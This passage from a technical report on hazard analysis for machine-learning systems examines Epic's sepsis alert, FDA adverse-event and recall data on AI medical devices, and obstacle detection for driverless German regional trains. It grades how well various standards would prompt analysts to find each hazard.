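How late an alert is depends on when treatment should begin, and Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train the second version, may put onset after that point. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Mass General Brigham, the median alert came 3.4 hours before onset. If the survey result applies there, a typical alert arrives more than three hours after clinicians would ideally have started treatment. However, clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a short case description than on a busy ward, so the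 true gap is probably smaller.

Obvious controls for alarm fatigue can themselves cause harm. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that looks false, and the mute then hides the later alert that matters. An analyst who checked the mute for new risks, as ISO 14971 requires, could have found this problem through analysis alone.

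Sending the alerts to a dedicated team seems better, and Epic's remark about rapid-response teams supports this. The team would still have to review many false alarms. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance, but the best site in the 2026 comparison reached 26%.

Encoded suspicion is the least obvious of the three hazards and arguably the worst, because the model gives its lowest scores to the patients it is meant to find. It also makes the model look good in ordinary tests, as with the 0.87 at Michigan. Removing antibiotics from the inputs helps, but the training labels can still encode suspicion. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis is labelled as not having had it. Training and most validation then treat a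 low score for that patient as correct.

### The new guidance on machine learning

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It explains what is different at each step of the existing standard when a device has learned from data, and adds no new process or requirements.

The new guide takes its approach and much of its content from AAMI TIR34971 (2023), a report by the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the certification organisation NSF says the older report was, for three years, the closest thing the field had to consensus guidance. The new guide greatly expands the report's table of hazards, to 15 rows that link hazards such as poor data, overfitting, bias and overtrust to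 sequences of events, harms and possible controls. Another annex lists questions for finding hazards, and a third has a six-level scale of autonomy. The guide also separates planned retraining from continuous learning after sale, since the two need different checks.

The final draft from ISO (2026) also calls for a team that includes people who know the clinical workflow and has knowledge of "what the data actually mean in clinical practice". Such a team could discover in one meeting that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. For example, a nurse could explain to an engineer who sees a blood-culture order as one more variable that it means a doctor is already worried.

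The guide is much weaker on numbers. NSF notes that the guide mentions sample sizes and drift detection but doesn't explain how to set them. A manufacturer would learn from it to worry about false alarms, but not how to decide whether 24 false alarms for each true alert is too many.

It also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. ISO 14971 still applies to those devices, but their makers get no list of hazards specific to such devices, for example a summary that invents a drug allergy or leaves out a real one. NSF considers the boundary unclear, because a language model can also work as a classifier that outputs only "sepsis" or "no sepsis".

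The gap already affects sepsis prediction. Dutta and colleagues describe newer models that use language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes, and they include suspicion of infection in the useful information to extract. The notes may well make predictions more accurate, but they also feed the doctor's suspicion directly into the model. The guide therefore does not cover the manufacturers who most need to check for this hazard.

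### Whether the model was a medical device

ISO 14971 is a standard for device manufacturers, so it matters whether US law treats a sepsis alert as a device. The law exempts clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not process medical images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

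In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the last condition, because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. It adds that people in a hurry rely too heavily on automated suggestions. CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists sepsis alerts among the guidance's examples of devices. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of its earlier wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition. Sepsis alerts still appear to count as devices despite this change.

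On that reading, Epic's model is a device. But the guidance isn't binding, and a product can meet the definition without anyone having reviewed it. The validation studies mention no FDA clearance for either version, although Dutta and colleagues cite a different sepsis tool that the FDA has authorised. Epic's model most likely reached hundreds of hospitals as a feature of their record software, without review as a device. Epic may have analysed the risks anyway, but it probably didn't have to show a regulator an ISO 14971 analysis.

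Even full regulation would have left a gap, because ISO 14971 puts its duties on the manufacturer, while a hospital committee chooses the alert threshold and hospitals can retrain the second version of the model. The threshold affects how many alarms are false more than any other setting does. In the 2026 comparison, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another.

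### Grades for the three hazards

The grades apply whether or not the law required anyone to use the text.

| Text | Late alert | Alarm fatigue | Encoded suspicion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Contained | Contained | Contained | Risks to health include all three |
| prEN 18228, free text | Prompted | Prompted | Contained | Sales claims lead to hard-to-spot cases, and foreseeable behaviour leads to ignored alerts |
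| NIST framework | Contained | Prompted | Prompted | MAP 2.2 covers how people use outputs, and MAP 2.3 covers construct validation |
| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Contained | Contained | Contained | "Machine learning" and "level of automation" are too broad here |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Contained | Absent | Contained | The report deals with failures of learned components, not with tired staff |
| ISO 14971 | Prompted | Prompted | Contained | The analyst has to trace events from intended use and misuse to an untreated patient |
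| ISO/TS 24971-2, free text | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | The team has to know what the data mean in practice |

The European draft and ISO 14971 get the same grades because they use the same procedure. For these hazards, the cross-sector version is just as good without medicine-specific content, as long as someone on the team knows how a hospital ward works.

NIST's framework addresses encoded suspicion better than ISO 14971 does. The framework's prompt on construct validation would lead an analyst to ask whether the score measures infection or a doctor's worry about infection. Under ISO 14971, an analyst could thoroughly assess what could go wrong for the patient without ever examining what a blood-culture order indicates. The medical guidance did not cover this problem until 2026, eight years after Epic released the model.

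## Adverse-event reports on machine-learning medical devices

A single case such as the sepsis model can't show which hazards are common. For devices on the US market, the obvious source is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

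These reports matter more because few makers have tested their AI devices on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

### How the 266 events were chosen and coded

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia published a study of 266 MAUDE events involving machine-learning devices. According to the university's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of the events involved problems with acquiring data, and 11% involved problems in the device itself, including its algorithms.

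The FDA's records don't reliably show which devices use machine learning, so researchers compiled 508 candidates from published lists and searched for reports on them from January 2015 to October 2021. They kept a report only if the device's approval documents or marketing material described machine learning, which left 25 devices. Two researchers independently read each report and assigned it one main cause, then settled their disagreements. Manufacturers had filed 241 of the 266 reports, so most of the causes are based on the manufacturer's own account.

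One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the events. The last column below is my estimate of the shares without that model, assuming all its events belong in the first row.

| Main problem | Events | Share | Share without the mammography machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data captured, because parts moved, broke, overheated or stopped | 203 | 76% | 23% |
| Faulty data captured, such as images with artefacts | 15 | 6% | 18% |
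| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% | 30% |
| Other software fault in the device | 3 | 1% | 4% |
| Wrong settings, calibration or positioning by the user | 11 | 4% | 13% |
| Use for something the device can't do or shouldn't be used for | 7 | 3% | 9% |

In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the machine captured no usable data at all. For example, scanner arms moved without a command and compression plates came loose. The label "problems with data" is therefore misleading, because it suggests poor training data or blurred images. Most of these failures could also occur in mammography machines with no learned component. The algorithm's share roughly triples when that one machine is excluded, so the study is weak evidence that algorithms rarely cause trouble.

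### Three ways a working device can mislead

Five of the reports describe people who had a heart attack while their home electrocardiogram (ECG) device displayed "normal sinus rhythm". The device detects irregular rhythms, but a heart can beat regularly during a heart attack, so the reading could be correct and still falsely reassure the user. One person with a completely blocked artery delayed going to hospital because of the reading. The manufacturer classed these events as use errors because the device is labelled as unable to detect heart attacks. The label is accurate, but someone with chest pain is unlikely to think about the difference between a rhythm and a blockage.

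In another case, an ultrasound user replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings with their own. The signals of a leaking heart valve then didn't show up, treatment came late, and the patient died. Nobody knows how much the delay contributed to the death. If the signs of disease never reached the algorithm, improving it would not have helped.

The third case involved radiotherapy planning. A user working from home on a small laptop screen clicked the wrong function and moved the target area. The colleagues who reviewed and approved the plan missed the change, and the first treatment was delivered to the wrong place. In a related event, the planning software had not been validated for the treatment couch. The couch's density differed from the modelled density, so the calculated dose was wrong.

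### Whether use errors are more dangerous

Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 events that the team attributed to how the device was used, compared with 33 of the 248 it attributed to the device itself. Harm was about four times as likely in the use events (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). More than half of the 43 harms were extra X-rays, mostly because a failed scan had to be repeated.

The reporting rules could produce much of this difference. A manufacturer must report a harmless malfunction that could seriously hurt someone if it happened again, but generally not a harmless mistake by someone using a working device. Use errors therefore tend to enter the database only after they have hurt someone. If 57 harmless use errors went unreported over those seven years, the actual rates of harm would be equal. The examples still show that use errors can injure people, but the fourfold ratio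 is a poor basis for setting priorities.

### Recalls

Recalls are a separate measure from adverse-event reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to lost or delayed function and 14 to physical hazards.

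These proportions are not directly comparable with the MAUDE results, which look like the reverse, because the two studies classify different things. The Macquarie team tried to classify the origins of problems, whereas "diagnostic error" describes what the device got wrong, and its origin could be an algorithm, a sensor or a chemical reagent.

Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer show that a device is equivalent to one already on sale, usually without new tests on people. The team suggests that 510(k) may miss early failures. This is plausible, but many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which also raises the early share. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm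 the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. They combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems by an international set of codes. Of the recalled devices, 12 had a reported usage problem, 11 a software problem and 10 an output problem.

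Devices with a reported usage problem had roughly three times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The analysis records only whether a problem was ever reported, not whether the report came before the recall, so some reports may describe the reason for the recall.

In the same study, companies had recalled 12% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2% of standalone software. This simpler comparison is more informative because it supports the point about machines without relying on one mammography model. However, a software company may also fix a fault with an update that nobody labels a recall.

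### What the reports leave out

The choice of devices strongly affects the results. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports. The Macquarie team had left out glucose meters because it found no sign in their approval documents that they used machine learning. Both studies searched the same database over overlapping periods, but different products dominated their samples.

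Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) report in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI. They also doubt that every device on the FDA's separate list of AI devices belongs there.

The individual reports also lack detail. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 omitted the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports were coded as deaths, but the text of neither gave a reason to blame the device.

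The causes of reported events are also uncertain. One injury report concerned a heart-scan analysis that had wrongly cleared a patient, and the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. The Macquarie team coded another false negative from the same kind of analysis as an algorithm error. Whether an event is attributed to a person or to the software can depend on how thoroughly it was investigated. An old report may also describe a fault that no longer exists because the software has been updated. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 45% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

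Nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate without knowing how often people use the device. A device may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used or because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting.

The most serious gap in adverse-event reporting for learned systems is that many of their errors don't appear as distinct events. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This is consistent with a working device, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the device is badly wrong, and someone has to compare all 100 results to see it. Babic and colleagues point out that a system built on single-patient reports can't capture this kind of error, or a gradual decline in performance as the patient population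 changes. Such a system also misses useless alerts that doctors have learned to ignore, because they have no reason to report them.

### The sinus-surgery navigation system

The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found eight reports to the FDA in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. The reports describe at least ten injured people, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

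Reports did increase, but the role of AI is only alleged. According to most of the injury reports, the system gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. Both stroke patients sued, and one suit alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order protects the supporting documents.

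Reports per year rose about ninefold. Wider use of the system could explain part of the rise, as could lawsuits that prompted more reporting, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The rise is still a good reason to investigate, by comparing the positions shown on the screen with the real ones in both the old and new versions.

An analyst could have listed the hazard without that answer. The Macquarie sample, which ends in October 2021, already includes two cases of misplaced screws in computer-guided spinal surgery. In one, soft tissue may have pushed a needle off course, so that its path on the screen differed from its real one. That is enough to put "the display shows the instrument in the wrong place" on a hazard list for any surgical navigation system, with or without AI.

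Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices that appear on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. This is close to the Macquarie team's 9% for algorithm errors, but it may be too low, because a reporter who sees only a wrong result may not mention software. Manufacturers can also disagree with reporters. In at least 16 reports, people said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic says that its device missed only one.

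### How the frameworks' attention compares

Ong and colleagues name the risks usually associated with medical AI: uneven performance across patient groups, poor results in new settings, models that people can't interpret, and frequent updates. The cross-sector texts have a similar emphasis, with prompts on representative data, knowledge limits and explainability. None of the Macquarie categories corresponds to bias, drift or poor explainability, although any of these might have contributed to some of the 25 algorithm errors.

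Medical-device analysis covers the whole product and its user. The international codes that Ren and colleagues used have 27 top-level categories, including mechanical faults, temperature, compatibility, labelling and usage. One category covers both software and AI. The codes are meant for reporting problems, but an analyst can also use them as a checklist.

The table gives the best grade that any text of each kind earns for four hazards.

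| Hazard | Cross-sector texts | Medical-device texts |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner arm moves by itself and hits a patient | Contained: "hardware" in ISO/IEC 23894 | Prompted: codes for mechanical and electrical faults |
| An unsuitable couch changes the radiation dose | Contained: third-party components in NIST's MAP 4 | Prompted: the code for compatibility |
| A home ECG reassures someone having a heart attack | Prompted: knowledge limits in NIST's MAP 2.2 | Prompted: foreseeable misuse in ISO 14971 |
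| An algorithm misses disease more often in one group | Prompted: representative data in NIST's MAP 2.3 | Named since 2026: bias in ISO/TS 24971-2 |

The medical texts are more useful than the cross-sector prompts for hardware and accessories, which account for most of the reports. For the home ECG, the cross-sector prompts are just as useful, because a team that lists what the device can't detect will soon include heart attacks.

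Analysts following NIST's MAP 5.1, which calls for checking public incident reports, would also have found the ECG hazard once the first of those reports was public. Ranking hazards by the number of reports would be misleading, however, because it would put a loose compression plate far above an algorithm that misses more cancers in women with dense breast tissue. The technician notices the plate at once, but a missed cancer, like a missed case of sepsis, may never be reported.

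## Obstacle detection for a driverless regional train in Germany

Many metro lines already run without drivers, in tunnels or behind fences that keep people off the track. On a regional line, people can walk onto the rails and trees can fall across them, so a driver watches the track ahead. The German research project safe.trAIn, funded by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, studied how to show that a machine-learning system could safely take over this task. The project put no train into service, but its engineers built an example safety case for part of such a system. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports which parts of the argument the engineers could support.

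Rail engineers distinguish four grades of automation. In grade 2 the train drives itself while a driver in the cab checks that the track is clear. A grade 3 train has only an attendant. safe.trAIn studied grade 4 trains, which run with no staff on board who could operate them.

Several learned components share the perception task. One of them, the track detector, labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. An object matters mainly if it is in the train's path, so labelling errors could make the system ignore a real obstacle or brake for a harmless object beside the line.

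### Why a train is not like a car

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so trains need long distances to stop. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 700 metres and 40 seconds, while a car braking ten times as hard from the same speed needs about 70 metres. The train also can't steer around obstacles, so if its cameras first detect a fallen tree at 400 metres, it will hit the tree at almost 80 km/h.

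H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, tested detection at that distance. They used a public set of railway images with a standard object detector, then gave the detector British pictures of green signals 400 metres away. It detected none of them. The test was very small, and the image set emphasises tracks and obstacles rather than distant signals. But any small object that far away, including a child, covers only a handful of pixels.

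The railway also makes some things easier. The train's path is fixed, and maps can show every curve, platform and level crossing in advance. Signalling keeps trains apart, and automatic train protection brakes a train that goes too fast or runs past the point it has permission to reach. But neither system detects a tree or a person. The train also can't brake for everyone near the track, because there are people on almost every platform.

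### How a railway accepts a risk

The main process standard, EN 50126, covers a railway system from the first concept to decommissioning. Engineers analyse the risks before they design the system, and record each hazard in a hazard log with its causes, the accidents it could lead to and the measures against it.

EU law adds a common safety method, Regulation 402/2013. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2024), which the EU's rail research partnership revised in December 2025, applies the method to software for grade 3 and 4 trains. The regulation offers three ways to accept a risk:

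- **Codes of practice.** The engineers follow an established standard that fully controls the hazard. The team accepted the risk of speeding this way, because the European specification for train protection already covers it.
- **Similar reference systems.** The engineers compare the new system with an existing one whose safety is accepted. The team found none it could use, because driverless metros run in such different surroundings.
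- **Explicit risk estimation.** The engineers work out the risk themselves and compare it with a criterion. The team had to do this for most of its hazards.

For the third route, engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of the hazard, and derive from it how often each function may fail. That rate determines the safety integrity level (SIL), and with it how strict the development has to be. Europe's Rail starts from these values:

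| Worst credible accident | Tolerable failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | 1 in a billion hours | 4 |
| At least one death, very few people affected | 1 in 10 million hours | 2 |
| Injuries only | 1 in a million hours | 1 |
| Possible minor injury | 1 in 100,000 hours | None ("basic integrity") |

SIL 3 covers the rates between the top two rows. Independent safety barriers can relax a target. For example, if a door interlock fails only once in every 100 times it is needed, the software behind it is allowed to fail 100 times as often. This method resembles the car industry's HARA, but it uses numbers instead of letters and counts human intervention as a separate barrier instead of rating controllability.

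Under EN 50129, the supplier of a signalling system then collects the evidence in a safety case for independent assessment. EN 50716 covers the software. One of its tables rates design techniques by SIL, and machine learning gets a neutral rating only for software with no SIL.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to EN 50716 from April 2026, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. Much of it concerns AI tools that help engineers write code, tests and documents. For learned software on the train itself, the draft lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those in development can confidently solve:

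- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can inspect
- checking that it has learned the right function
- coping with adversarial attacks and missing causality

The list is honest, but nothing in it is specific to railways. The draft's example of successful machine learning is predicting protein shapes. National members could comment until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

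### What a tolerable rate means for a detector

Suppose a train meets an obstacle once every 10,000 hours, and the railway tolerates one missed obstacle every 10 million hours, which is the table's rate for accidents that could kill someone. The train will meet 1,000 obstacles in 10 million hours, so the detector may miss one in 1,000.

Testers would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, by the rule applied earlier to Waymo and school buses. At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, 3,000 real encounters would take 30 million hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years to reach that total.

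The encounters also have to be independent. Two minutes of video at 25 frames per second contain 3,000 images, but if they all show the same fallen tree, they count as one encounter. If hitting the obstacle could derail a full train, the tolerable rate drops to one miss in a billion hours, so the testers need 300,000 encounters.

The figure of one obstacle per 10,000 hours is invented, and the true rate depends on the line. On a route beside a bathing lake, people might cross the track ten times as often in summer. The detector would then be allowed to miss only one obstacle in 10,000, even though neither the software nor the tolerable rate had changed.

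Rail engineers apply such rates mainly to random equipment faults. For software, they normally rely on the strict development methods for each SIL to keep errors out, rather than proving the rates by testing. A learned detector fits neither approach, because its misses aren't random faults and EN 50716 has no established methods for preventing them.

### From a general concern to evidence

safe.trAIn tried to fill this gap with a method called the "landscape of AI safety concerns". Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, demonstrate it on the track detector. The team starts from a published list of problems typical of AI, drops those that don't apply and adds any that are missing. Specialists in rail, safety and AI then break each concern down into goals for this particular train. They turn each goal into a requirement that the system either meets or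 doesn't, and decide what evidence would settle it.

| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | The people who label images know the guideline | Results of a knowledge test |
| Inaccurate labels | Known effect of wrong labels | Training on flawed labels changes performance by no more than a set amount | Comparison of two trained models |
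| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and artificial images | The difference stays below a threshold | Scores on both sets |
| Synthetic data | Similar internal response to both | The patterns of neuron activity differ by less than a threshold | Comparison of the two distributions |
| Lack of robustness | Reliable detection in all specified conditions | The score reaches a threshold for each condition | Tests on altered images |

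Labelling shows why the list needs people who know the product. One person may mark only the metal rails as track, while another marks the whole track bed. A detector trained on both kinds of label would locate the track inconsistently, so the guideline has to define what counts as track before labelling starts.

For the scores, the researchers suggest intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and they agree on 900, the score is 900/1,100, or 0.82. But track 400 metres away covers so few pixels that a detector could miss all of it and still get a high score, even though that stretch matters most for braking.

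To make the general hazard "lack of robustness" specific to the train, the team lists sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. Fog and heavy rain matter for a regional train but not for a vehicle inside a factory. The team leaves out deliberate attacks on the images because they are very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis, and it requires specialists to approve that argument. Since nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, the team also aims to search for unknown conditions that make the detector fail.

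Most of these conditions would apply equally to a car. A rail engineer might add snow that hides the rails, or a junction where the image shows several tracks but the train will take only one. The method allows such additions, but someone on the team has to think of them.

The thresholds are placeholders that Schnitzer and colleagues leave for a mixed team of specialists to set. They warn that fixed limits for a single component could create false confidence, and state that the method does not estimate the probability of harm. An engineer could therefore meet every requirement without knowing whether the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 or one in 50.

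### What the project could not show

The project's full list has 22 concerns, and the team identified suitable methods for 17 of them. Some are tests, such as those for robustness, and others are reviews and documents, for example to justify the choice of model. The team considered one concern irrelevant and could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- **Synthetic data.** Methods exist for measuring the gap between real and artificial images, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the problem to be under control.
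- **Corner cases.** Engineers would need a way to find the rare situations within the specified conditions, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not work on this.
- **Data drift.** Methods for noticing changes during operation exist, but the project had not tried them on its train.

These gaps are serious because they affect the evidence that the calculation above requires. No railway can wait 30 million hours for 3,000 real obstacles, so most of the test images will have to be artificial or staged. A perfect score on artificial images proves little if they don't represent real ones well. Most rare obstacles are also corner cases.

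The team set aside one concern, concept drift, which is a change over time in what the system has to recognise. Zeller and Schnitzer argue that people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is true, but what people ride and carry does change, and e-scooters became common in far less time than a train stays in service. The team could treat new objects as data drift instead, but data drift is one of the four unresolved concerns.

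Zeller and Schnitzer consider such a list comparable with established methods of identifying hazards, but that seems too generous, because all 22 concerns are causes, such as poor labels or overfitting, and none describes a person in danger. The same list would suit the sepsis model with slight changes of wording. Schnitzer and colleagues themselves note its resemblance to the checklist that the European AI committee is preparing. The list is good for finding reasons why a detector might fail, but the engineers still need to know what the detector has to recognise.

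### What train drivers notice

In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) asked 33 German train drivers to rate the danger in 15 pictures taken from a train's point of view, explain each rating, and describe what would make the situation safer or more dangerous. The drivers made 11,741 relevant statements. When they talked about people, they mentioned mental states (what someone might perceive, know or intend) more often than anything except identity. When they talked about objects, they were mainly interested in what the object was.

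To the drivers, a worker who raises a hand has seen the train and will stay clear. Someone in a hood may not notice the train, and some drivers saw a hood worn in bright sunshine as a possible sign of suicide risk. A tree that has leaned towards the track for months is no cause for alarm. A stone on the rail may mean that children are hiding nearby to watch the train run over it. One picture showed an empty pram on the track. A driver said, "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," and expected her to run after it.

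The pram is the best example of a hazard that the generic list leaves out. A detector could recognise it correctly, and the software could calculate that hitting it would hardly damage the train. The train might then kill the mother, even though no label was wrong and no data had drifted.

Drivers may also be unable to prevent many of these accidents, because a person can step off a platform in two seconds and the train needs 40 seconds to stop. But a driver who expects trouble can sound the horn or brake early, and even a modest reduction in speed gives the person more time. A system that reacts only to objects already on the track can't take these precautions.

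The study is limited as evidence about safety because the drivers looked at still pictures with time to think, and nobody checked whether their judgements were right. The drivers sometimes disagreed, and some of their cues, such as dirty clothes as a sign of drunkenness, could easily mislead. The interviews are a good source of hazards to investigate, but they don't show that drivers outperform software.

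Hunter, McDermid and Burton interviewed eight British rail professionals, most of them current or former drivers, for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025). The participants stressed that drivers have to know signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres ahead, and learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. One participant pointed to ageing embankments and the derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran into washed-out debris. He also warned that closing a line sends passengers to the roads, where the risk is higher. An obstacle detector that stops trains too often could also push passengers onto the roads.

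The researchers recruited the participants through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, which has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs. That may explain some of the participants' caution about automation, but it hardly explains their knowledge of routes.

Hunter and colleagues are turning this knowledge into a seven-step method called SACRED, which aims to produce safety measures for automated railways. Its main example is a hypothetical, fully automated version of the Berlin S-Bahn. The method uses an operational domain model, which lists the hazards that any train would meet on a given route, instead of an operational design domain, which is tied to one system. Engineers who start from the route would have good reason to record the bathing lake and the illegal path across the track before choosing any software.

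In the published test of this approach, H and colleagues recorded 25 simulated runs into Newcastle and tried to predict the next power or brake setting. The test does not measure how well the approach finds hazards. A railway professional decided which information mattered most in each phase, such as the speed limit while cruising. Weighting the information this way raised accuracy by about 5% in most phases, but the team tuned the weights for the best results, so the gain is uncertain.

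### Hazards of a train without a driver

Europe's Rail approached the problem from the equipment. For every output of every software function, its engineers considered what would happen if the output came unprompted, didn't come, came early or late, or was wrong. These are nearly the same guide words as in the study of the mammography robot. The result is a list of 43 hazards, including these:

- The doors open where there is no safe place to get off.
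- The train moves while passengers are boarding, or with someone stuck in a door.
- People remain on board when the train goes out of service.
- The train fails to sound its horn to warn people of its presence.

Almost none of this overlaps with safe.trAIn's list, partly because Europe's Rail left perception to another team. None of the 43 hazards involves training data, and doors are missing from the 22 AI concerns. An engineer who used only the AI list would miss that the driver and other staff also look after passengers, and that a person or system has to take over those duties.

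The passenger alarm rule becomes dangerous without a driver. Under current European guidance, the train brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge an alarm within 10 seconds, but the driver can override this and continue to a safe place. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre that the train can't always reach. Without a connection, the train could stop automatically in a tunnel with a fire on board. As with Cruise's pull-over, a safety measure could endanger people.

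The safety team also couldn't confirm the designers' assumption that the module that drives the train would need no SIL. The designers had assumed this partly to keep the module compatible with grade 2 trains. For the module's door-opening function, the team arrived at a limit of one failure in a billion hours, or SIL 4.

An earlier project had identified some of these problems, but it gave its hazard list to the designers with little further discussion, and several gaps remained in the next version of the specification. Europe's Rail attributes the gaps to a lack of planned communication between the two groups. Even a good hazard analysis needs people who have the time and responsibility to act on it.

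Europe's Rail also notes that codes of practice usually assume a driver in the cab. That probably explains why the knowledge in the German interviews is so hard to find in rail documents. Equipment standards list how equipment can fail, but judging whether someone is about to step onto the track was the driver's job, so engineers had no equipment function to analyse.

### Grades for the two hazards

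One hazard is that the system recognises an obstacle on the track too late or not at all. The other is that it recognises a person beside the track but doesn't react, and the person then steps in front of the train.

| Text | Missed obstacle | Person about to step onto the track | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Contained | Prompted, narrowly | The paragraph on people under 18 leads to children near the line |
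| prEN 18228, free text | Contained | Contained | Someone beside the track is not a user in the ordinary sense |
| NIST framework | Prompted | Prompted | MAP 2.2 leads to the detector's range, and MAP 5.1 to accident reports |
| ISO/IEC 23894, headings | Contained | Contained | "Complexity of the environment" is too broad |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Contained | Absent | In the second case no component fails |
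| Common safety method, as Europe's Rail applied it | Prompted | Prompted | "Late" and "omission" lead to missed obstacles, and the horn leads to people who need a warning |
| EN 50716 with draft amendment, free text | Contained | Absent | The text covers training data, but what the train should react to comes from elsewhere |
| safe.trAIn's 22 concerns | Prompted | Contained | Robustness and corner cases lead to missed obstacles, but nothing leads to a person's intentions |

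NIST's framework works better here than in the Cruise case because there are hardly any reports about AI-driven trains on open lines. A team that followed MAP 5.1 would therefore soon turn to ordinary railway accidents and find many in which a person walked in front of a train.

The grade for the common safety method depends on who applies it. The regulation sets out the procedure, but the entry about the horn came from engineers at rail companies who knew that drivers use it to warn people. Someone from outside the industry following the same procedure might have listed only the horn's electrical faults.

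None of these texts would prompt an analyst to consider that a mother might run after an empty pram on the track. A rail standard could include an annex of such cases, drawn from interviews with drivers on different kinds of line. The German interviews averaged 54 minutes each, so collecting the cases would take much less time than 30 million hours of test running.

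## The lost speed restrictions on Britain's Cambrian railway line

Hardly any well-documented rail accidents seem to have involved machine learning. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) does not appear to have investigated one, although other countries' investigators may have published cases that are harder to find. The nearest well-documented case involves ordinary software without machine learning. In October 2017 a signalling computer in Wales restarted and stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains, while the signallers' screen showed them as in place. RAIB's investigation shows in detail how rail specialists had analysed the hazards.

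### Rail incidents that involve AI

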